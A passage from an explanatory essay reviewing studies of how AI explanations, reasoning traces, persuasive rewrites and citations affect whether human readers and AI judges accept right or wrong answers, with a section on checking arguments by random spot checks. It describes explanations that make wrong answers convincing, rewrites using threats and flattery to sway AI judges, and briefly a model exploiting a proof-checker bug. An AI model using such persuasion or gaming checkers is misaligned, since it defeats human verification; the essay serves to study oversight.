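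The raw percentages support the same conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. All four groups that saw an explanation were more accurate than the answer-only group, and the trace and two-sided groups tied at 60.4%. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided group both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the group that saw a summary also did both, by smaller margins.

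What they report about false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, has a similar problem. They say in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but in their results it was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. They suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right from wrong. That is probably true, but it also implies that the explanations gave the other groups some information for judging the answers.

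However, the experiment is too small to settle the matter. The results are reported as percentages, without significance tests or margins of error. Each group gave about 200 verdicts, so a difference in accuracy between two groups has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, even if we generously ignore that the verdicts are not independent (each person gave eight, and four of the eight problems were the same for everybody). The largest gain in accuracy was 6.6 points, and the corresponding gain in d′ was about 0.4, with a margin of about 0.5. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers only just exceeds its margin of about 13, and with so many comparisons, one result of that size could easily be chance. Detecting a 6.6-point gain with reasonable confidence would take over 100 people in each group. The data are therefore compatible with the explanations having helped readers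 a good deal or not at all.

On problems that participants said they could not solve, their verdicts were correct 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with the full trace. A one-sided explanation thus left these readers at about chance, and no form of justification made their judgement close to reliable. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with no explanation, at 80% correct. These subgroups are smaller still, so the order of the conditions means little.

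After each verdict, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full traces. If these ratings tracked faithfulness, the full traces would have scored higher, because a different model wrote the one-sided explanations and had no part in producing the answers. Readers accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. The answer was right in about 55% of the cases where they found the trace helpful and 44% of the others (calculated from the published figures). Readers therefore treated a feeling of understanding, which was only slightly informative, as strong evidence that the answer was right.

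The two-sided explanation had the highest likelihood ratio, though one of the paper's examples suggests that its arguments against an answer can be weak. In that example, the model correctly evaluated an integral. The solution had no mistakes, so the reasons given for doubting it were only mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting to halve the result. A reader who cannot do the integral cannot tell such a list from a list of real errors, and may become more cautious. In this experiment, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of the answers overall, the same share as people who saw no explanation, so general caution does not explain their higher likelihood ratio.

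Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims with a search engine, with explanations from a language model, or with both. People who read the explanations were faster than those who used the search engine and about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Search results and explanations together were no better than search results alone. Later experiments on debate, in which two advisers argue against each other, test two-sided explanations more thoroughly.

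### Questions with surprising answers

A larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer result on acceptance. The researchers turned facts from two children's trivia books into questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They kept 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Then 308 participants answered eight questions each with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta was right on half of the questions, and each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. To produce the explanations, the researchers gave ChatGPT a right or wrong answer and asked it to say why that answer was correct.

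| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Without sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because most people's own guess on these questions was the wrong answer, so Theta's mistakes sounded right to them and its correct answers sounded odd. A likelihood ratio below 1 means that an answer was slightly less likely to be right if the reader agreed with it. This would not happen with an ordinary mix of questions, but it can happen on any subject where common sense misleads people, and good advice is especially valuable on those subjects.

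Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. As in the exam study, the rise was larger for right answers, so the ratio improved but stayed below 1. Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two rises and conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Their participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources scored an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This is probably the most direct test of premise 2 in any of these experiments, because participants rated the justification itself. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to follow up on 71%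 of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%.

Links to sources, without an explanation, raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. Participants opened a link in only about 28% of cases, but 45 people wrote afterwards that they had departed from Theta's answer because a linked page contradicted it. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the benefit. People who saw both were right on 23.1% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 31.8% for links alone and 21.8% for the answer alone.

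Participants also relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. The one about Brazil, for example, answered yes, but then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. The contradictions were easy to see, in short paragraphs on simple subjects. The other nine wrong answers had explanations without any, so a reader who objected only to contradictions would have accepted three-quarters of the mistakes.

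### Persuasive wording and length

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, predicted before collecting their data that people would accept a model's advice more often when its explanation was more persuasive. Their 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and guessed either whether that person's income was above a certain level or, if the person was a pupil, whether they had passed a class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied a prediction. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After every guess, participants learned whether they had been right.

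The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. They did affect how often people followed the prediction, but only the neutral explanation increased this significantly compared with the prediction alone. The increase from the persuasive explanation was close to significant. The extremely persuasive explanation, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it off-putting.

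In a further, unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right from wrong predictions. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones, and this ability seemed to weaken. Fewer people did better than GPT-4o after reading persuasive explanations (22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive styles) than after seeing only the prediction (30%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

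Explanations had less chance to help in this test than they usually would. The participants could see the same facts as the model, so an explanation could add only an interpretation. Those facts also didn't determine the answer, so even a good argument from them would sometimes lead to a wrong prediction, as in the example of the patients with chest pain.

Length seems to matter as well as tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared how confident people were in a model's answers with how often those answers were right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers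 from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore help a reader who knows nothing about the subject, but only if its tone varies with the chance that the answer is right.

### AI judges who could see the evidence

AI systems often judge the answers of other AI systems, both in training and in tests, and they are much easier to experiment on than people. Cai and colleagues tested 14 models that can read images as judges. The questions were about medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to provoke mistakes. The judges saw the image as well as the proposed answer, so they could in principle check the answer, but many of the questions were too hard for them. When they answered the questions themselves, they were right only 52% of the time on average.

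The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Each judge saw every answer alone and with several kinds of text attached, so any change in its verdicts must come from the text or from chance. A plain justification was a model's explanation of an answer it was given. Reasoning was what the same model wrote while producing an answer. For the persuasive arguments, a model rewrote the reasoning with each of 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority. The two controls were an empty explanation, which was a paragraph about "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" that would fit any image, and a mismatched explanation, which was reasoning about a different question in the same field.

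| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% | 1.33 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 1.24 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 1.24 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 1.25 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 1.37 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 1.80 |

These figures are averages over the 14 judges, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from those averages. With any of the three plausible kinds of text, the judges rejected 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. They also rejected about 11 points fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Both drops in rejection rates reflect the threshold shift described in the first section, which came without a clear change in average d′.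 For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is consistent with a modest gain or loss but not a large one.

Plausible explanations also changed the judges' most confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible one, and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty explanation, it accepted 10% and called 7% "definitely correct", which gives a rough idea of how often the verdicts would have changed anyway.

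Deliberate persuasion swayed the judges no more than a plain justification did. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the arguments contained, and the ratings did not correlate with how far the judges were swayed. Threats, which were rated highest, reduced rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while a style that simply packed in information, which was rated lowest, reduced it by 14.4. If human readers are similar, watching for flattery, pressure or salesmanship will not protect them, because a calm paragraph of relevant-sounding reasons sways them just as much. Marusich and colleagues' experiment, which used neutral explanations, also suggests this.

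The controls help show what influenced the judges. The empty explanation made them slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation did not persuade them. It had to support the particular answer. The mismatched explanation made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected 54% of the right answers when it was attached. Their task was to judge the answer against the image, and the answers were no worse than before. They treated a bad justification as a reason to reject the answer, just as they treated a plausible one as a reason to accept it. Premise 4 is meant to rule out such false rejections.

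On the first set of questions, explanations did not lead two of the judges to accept more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and between 63.5% and 67.7% when plausible text came with them. An empty explanation had nearly the same effect, and a mismatched one affected Gemini less than it affected any other judge, so Gemini seems to have made little use of the explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers with explanations, and its d′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation, which suggests that much of the gain did not come from the content of the explanations. On a second set of questions, about everyday scenes, explanations did make Luna more likely to accept wrong answers.

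The smaller open-weight models were the most easily swayed. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points on average, compared with 4 to 13 points for the four other commercial models. Stronger models may therefore be less vulnerable. The commercial models also ran at the lowest reasoning level their makers offer, and might do better at a higher one. When Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers.

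Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. For another set of questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, Cai and colleagues had a model invent wrong answers and persuasive arguments for them. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers shown alone and 77% of those shown with arguments. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of these questions correctly itself, but it also accepted more of the wrong answers after reading the arguments. On the everyday scenes, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers shown alone, 57.5% of those shown with an explanation, and 50.3% of those shown with both an explanation and a red box around the object the answer named. The box correctly marked that object but had no bearing on whether it was the right answer.

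### Why a justification makes an answer easier to believe

One explanation comes from the psychologist Derek Koehler, who in 1991 reviewed experiments in which people had to explain why something might be true, or imagine that it was. Afterwards, they were more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that to explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for what they know. In doing so, they notice the evidence that fits, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. Some of this effect remains after the exercise.

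The people in those experiments built the explanations themselves, whereas the user of a language model reads a finished one. But to follow it, she too has to suppose that the answer is right and see how the reasons lead to it. When the bakery owner reads that her winter takings are too low to cover two rents, she pictures a bad January with two landlords to pay, not a busy second shop, unless something prompts her to. If this is how it works, a careful reader is not necessarily safer than a careless one, because following an argument closely makes its conclusion seem likely.

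Careless reading may also be to blame. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often don't engage deeply with an explanation and judge it instead by its fluency or superficial signs of expertise. People also tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Palod and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces convince people because they resemble an expert working through a problem on paper. This could explain the effect of length, and why participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated justifications for right and wrong answers the same. It fits less well with the full traces' low ratings for helpfulness, since these were longer than any of the other explanations and looked the most like expert work.

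People may also trust a system more just because it gives reasons. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants treated an answer without an explanation as a warning sign, and 28 wrote that they had gone against Theta for this reason. An empty explanation did not increase the AI judges' trust, however. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Palod and colleagues showed people an empty or mismatched explanation, so their results cannot separate the effect of receiving reasons from the effect of their content.

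Finally, an attentive and fair-minded reader may lack the knowledge to find the flaw. Someone who has never studied calculus will see little difference between a correct integration and an incorrect one. This would explain why explanations have helped people with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, where a reader can follow the steps without special knowledge. It does not explain why judges who knew the answer still sometimes abandoned it.

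These accounts suggest different remedies. If readers adopt the model's answer while following its reasons, they should form their own view first. Cai and colleagues tested this by telling ten AI judges to work out their own answer before assessing the proposed one. Faced with persuasive arguments, the judges rejected 13% more of the wrong answers than they did without the instruction. Telling them to be conservative raised the number by 25%, though the effect varied widely and one judge became slightly worse. A general instruction to be strict mainly raises the threshold for accepting any answer, so it suits a reader who suspects that the model is often wrong. Forming a view first could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if their own view is better than a guess. Most of the people in Kim and colleagues' pilot study would have started from the wrong answer.

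## Justifications whose steps or sources can be checked

The readers in the exam and trivia experiments mostly had to judge a justification by how it read. They might have done better if they could have tested parts of it, for example by redoing a calculation, comparing a claim with the text it describes or reading a cited passage. How much such checks help depends on how much of the argument they cover and how well the reader can carry them out.

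### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language, rather than a proof for people to read. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

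According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments, and other mathematicians are trying to extract an explanation they can follow. There is almost no doubt about the conclusion, even though hardly anyone understands the argument. This differs from the exam study, where readers often felt they understood the reasoning behind wrong answers.

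People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and found that they matched. That statement is only a few lines long, so mathematicians can read it and judge whether it matches what Riemann meant. The checkers also confirmed that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions.

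The kernel can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. A model trained to satisfy the kernel could learn to exploit such a bug, so premise 3, that nobody has trained the model to produce whatever the reader accepts, matters a little even here. People usually guard against this by running the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

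A check like this requires a claim with an exact formal statement. The advice "Wait a year before taking the second shop" doesn't have one, and neither does most scientific reasoning, so outside mathematics a person usually has to check the reasoning.

### When the model and the expert disagree

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, then compared each model's answer with the contributing physicist's. With web search and code execution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

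Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they reviewed these with the expert physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists had corrected their solutions, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. The errors could be found because a calculation can be redone to see which side went wrong.

This procedure catches only some mistakes, because only a disagreement prompted a second look. If Astra had repeated an error in a physicist's solution, its answer would have counted as correct. Two independent calculations seldom produce the same wrong number, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the calculations were not always independent.

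A larger audit suggests that faulty answer keys are common in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions from four collections that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently failed at every attempt. The model was actually wrong in only 12 cases. In 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, once because it treated the equal expressions P/(3√6) and √6P/18 as different. In the other 143, the question or the reference answer was at fault. Questions that a strong model gets "wrong" every time are especially likely to have a bad key, so the proportion of faulty questions or keys would be lower among ordinary disagreements. Even so, a reader whose answer differs from a strong model's should recheck both.

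A reader could check nearly every step and still miss some of the model's real errors. In all four attempts at one quantum field theory problem, the model correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128. It was supposed to add them, but it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A reader who checked only the three factors would have found nothing wrong. In three of the four attempts at another problem, the model took a minus sign from a published paper that computes a related quantity. The paper is correct, and a reader who looked it up would have found the sign there, but the sign did not apply to this calculation. A reader therefore has to check that the conclusion answers the question and that each source applies to the case, just as the mathematicians had to check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

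*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found, using 75 problems in quantum field theory, that models can also reach correct answers in physics through faulty reasoning. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results do not show how often Astra did this.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Readers without expert knowledge can also check an argument if everything they need is in front of them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using logic questions from the LSAT. Each question gives a short passage and four possible answers, so a reader can compare an explanation with the passage. The participants were 80 university students with backgrounds in science and engineering, in four groups of 20. Each student answered ten difficult questions with help from ChatGPT-5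 and earned money for every correct answer. ChatGPT-5 was right on six of the questions and wrong on four.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
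| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the AI's explanations, participants accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which an increase in trust alone could not have produced. They scored 72.5% and were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. They still failed to correct 52.5% of the AI's errors, either keeping its answer or choosing another wrong one. They therefore accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance was at least 89.2/52.5, or 1.7. That is higher than for any form of explanation in the exam study.

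Explanations did not help in the same way with RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks one of eight panels to complete the pattern in a grid of shapes. In the first of two experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either its explanation in words or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced its answer. They could change their own answer each time.

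| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation or heat map | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation increased only their confidence. Cohen and colleagues also found that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation, so it did not help them notice the mistake.

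The second RAVEN experiment put 100 students in five groups of 20. Those who worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw explanations in words agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers, nearly as many as in the LSAT study. But when the AI was wrong, they found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw a probability for each option. The differences in this measure across the four groups were not quite statistically significant.

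The results may differ partly because LSAT arguments are in words, like the model's explanations, while RAVEN readers have to translate sentences about shapes back into pictures. Still, students could see the whole puzzle, so in principle they could have checked a claim such as "each row adds one circle". Other differences between the experiments may matter as much. The RAVEN explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had such trouble counting the shapes that the researchers sometimes had to supply the numbers.

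The researchers also prompted the two models differently. They told ChatGPT-5 to comment on every LSAT option and how it related to the argument, but asked Claude to explain only the option it chose for each puzzle. Students who doubted ChatGPT-5's answer could therefore read about the right one too, while students who doubted Claude's had to find the alternative themselves. This could account for much of the difference in how many errors the students corrected, but no group saw LSAT explanations that covered only the chosen option, which would have helped test this.

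The size of the LSAT effect is also uncertain. The 24-percentage-point gain in accuracy is too large to be chance among these students, but the figures for correcting the AI's errors come from only four questions. If the explanation for just one of those questions made the AI's mistake obvious, that alone could have raised the correction rate by up to 25 points. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence on error correction is. The study also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without AI help.

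### Checking a sample of the steps

A long argument may have more steps than a reader has time to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a reader can safely accept such an argument after checking only some of its steps. They start from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who makes mistakes.

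The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true, such as that each speaker is available and that no two sessions overlap in the same room. She makes this list herself so that the model cannot influence it. Then she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the requirement is that a speaker called Lee can attend both of her sessions, but the records put one at 10:00 to 10:30 and the other at 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails regardless of the model's answer, and that one failure is enough to reject the claim.

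A passed check is only weak evidence, but its strength has a known minimum. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement on the list is false. With 100 requirements, a random draw has at least a 1% chance of hitting a false one, so a faulty schedule passes each check at most 99% of the time. Call this upper limit q. The organiser may also make mistakes, so let c be the lowest probability that she carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong is a pass, and the limit rises to

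q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Let a be the lowest probability that the model gives her usable information when the claim is true. After n checks:

chance that a false claim passes them all ≤ q̄ⁿ

chance that a true claim passes them all ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The first limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked so far. She decides in advance how small the limit must be before she accepts the claim.

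Suppose a reader uses this method on a long argument, and at least a fifth of its steps must be flawed if its conclusion is false. When the conclusion is false, a random step then passes at most 80% of the time, so q is 0.8. If she makes no mistakes, the probability that 14 random checks all pass is at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, compared with 5.5% for 13 checks. If she gets 2% of her checks wrong, the limit for 14 checks rises only to 4.7%. But she then accepts a true argument only about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴), even if the model always gives her what she needs, because a mistake on any of the 14 checks makes her reject it.

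On these figures, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 75/4.7, or 16, far higher than in any of the experiments with human readers so far. Her rejection has a ratio of about 0.26. If the model is right nine times in ten, roughly 70% of the arguments she rejects will be correct. She can avoid most of these false rejections by rechecking any step that seems to fail. If her mistakes on the two checks are independent, she accepts 99% of true arguments, and the limit for false ones rises only to 5.0%. But a mistake that comes from not understanding the subject will probably recur, so rechecking helps mainly with careless slips.

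The method requires many more checks when flaws are rare. The table shows how many random checks the reader needs to keep false acceptances below 5%, assuming she never passes a flawed step. The last column shows how often she would accept a true argument if she wrongly rejected 2% of good steps and did not recheck them.

| Share of steps flawed when the conclusion is false | Checks needed | True arguments accepted |
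|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 90% |
| 20% | 14 | 75% |
| 10% | 29 | 56% |
| 5% | 59 | 30% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.2% |

If one step in a 100-step justification is flawed, a reader who checks 14 steps at random will miss it 87% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 299 checks if she picks from all 100 steps each time, because she will often pick the same step again. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it takes 332 if the checks are only 90% reliable. Even if she never repeats a step, she has to check 95 of the 100, so she might as well check them all and recheck any that fail.

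One flaw can make a conclusion false, and the AI jury described earlier found only about two fatal defects in the average wrong solution. That is a small share of the steps in a long solution, so a reader who spot-checks a few lines and finds them correct learns very little about whether there is a mistake elsewhere.

A well-chosen check can avoid this difficulty. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two matrices (large tables of numbers). Checking a few random entries of the result would probably miss a single wrong one. The mathematician Rusins Freivalds showed in 1977 that it is better to multiply both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random list of zeros and ones, then compare. This comparison exposes any mistake at least half the time, so five comparisons miss it at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example, using illustrative figures for human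 reliability, in which a person who does the whole multiplication directly would accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for someone who does five of the random checks. Nobody has found a similar check for arguments in ordinary language.

Readers usually check the steps that look suspicious rather than picking steps at random. This is sensible when mistakes look suspicious, but a model's most convincing mistakes will not. The model's replies can also influence which question the reader asks next. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend making a fixed share of the checks random and letting the reader's doubts guide the rest. They count only the random checks as protection in their calculation. For the schedule with 100 requirements, if a fifth of the checks are random and the organiser is 90% reliable, she would need 1,663 checks to guarantee a false-acceptance rate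 below 5%. Following up her doubts may catch many conflicts sooner, but their calculation does not guarantee this.

The complete list of requirements is harder to obtain for advice than for a schedule. The organiser can write down everything a conflict-free schedule requires, but a reader who checks the steps in a model's argument gets her list from the model, so it lacks any consideration the model left out. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and preferences from their guarantees because these have no agreed truth to check against.

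Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people, but they report simulations in which one model questions another and decides whether to accept its answer. The questioning model does not follow the prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 (the percentages count an answer that Sonnet later changed as not accepted). On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A person who questions a model on an unfamiliar subject may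 well do the same.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

For many questions, the only practical check is to read the source. In the trivia experiment, links to sources helped readers resist wrong answers, although the readers opened few of the links. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made sure that readers looked at the sources. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows the model's answer alongside the passages it cites. The study used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

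Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and could keep or change their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that the physicians would judge the text rather than the guideline's reputation. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Because every physician answered unaided first, part of the gain could have come from thinking about the question a second time.

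Three physicians judged each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted CORA's answer as supported if at least two of the three found a passage that supported it. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting passage | 143 | 11 |
| No supporting passage | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 168 | 24 |

CORA answered 87.5% of these questions correctly. Of its 168 right answers, 143 had a supporting passage (85%), compared with 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Right answers were therefore about 1.9 times as likely as wrong ones to have a supporting passage, and about 0.27 times as likely to lack one. Finding a supporting passage raises the probability that an answer is right to 93%, and finding none lowers it to 66%. If CORA had been right only half the time and these likelihood ratios had stayed the same, the probabilities would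 have been 65% and 22%.

Finding no support is therefore more informative than finding some, and a reader who finds that none of the cited passages supports the answer has good reason to look further. Both ratios are rough, because there were only 24 wrong answers. They may also overstate how well this check would work for other readers. The physicians knew the subject, while a patient reading the same passages would have less knowledge to draw on. The physicians had also seen CORA's answer before they rated the passages. Although the researchers told them to ignore whether they thought the answer was right, some may have been more willing to see support for an answer they already believed.

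Chanda and colleagues then looked at what happened when either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. For this analysis, they used each physician's own ratings of the passages.

| | Physician saw support for CORA's answer | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

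When CORA was wrong and its passages did not seem to support its answer, physicians who had the correct answer kept it 92% of the time. When a passage did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their own only 34.8% of the time. Once physicians had found apparent support, they switched to CORA's answer almost as often when it was wrong (65%, or 15 of 23 cases) as when it was right (77%).

The groups are small. If three of the 23 decisions behind the 34.8% had gone the other way, the figure would have moved by 13 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 53%. Supporting and unsupporting passages were also not randomly assigned, so a physician who already doubted an answer may have read the passage more generously and then changed the answer because of those doubts. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the study cannot show how much of it the passages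 caused.

Trusting the passages was also a good policy on average. In 144 cases, a physician saw support for CORA's answer and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of these (84%). By changing their minds in those cases, the physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15. Where they saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases, and they would have scored higher by accepting its answer more often. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern with other AI advice, but the average gain doesn't help a patient whose physician had the right diagnosis at first and then abandoned it.

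A source can support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. As in the chest-pain example, a guideline can correctly recommend a treatment for most patients with a condition when the patient in question is an exception. The answer key may also contain mistakes, as the physics audits found. Other passages were probably about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that settled the question. A reader can guard against this last problem by asking whether the passage would have led her to the answer if she had not already seen it.

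CORA may cite passages that did not lead to its answer. The model received up to ten passages, chose an option and listed the passages it had used, but nobody tested whether that list was accurate. The physicians judged only 60.6% of the cited passages to support the answer. On the larger set of exam questions from which the study drew, giving Llama the passages raised its accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that it could have answered most of the questions from what it had learned in training. Some of its citations may therefore be post-hoc explanations, which matters most when a passage is on the right topic but does not establish the answer.

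## Hearing one side and hearing both

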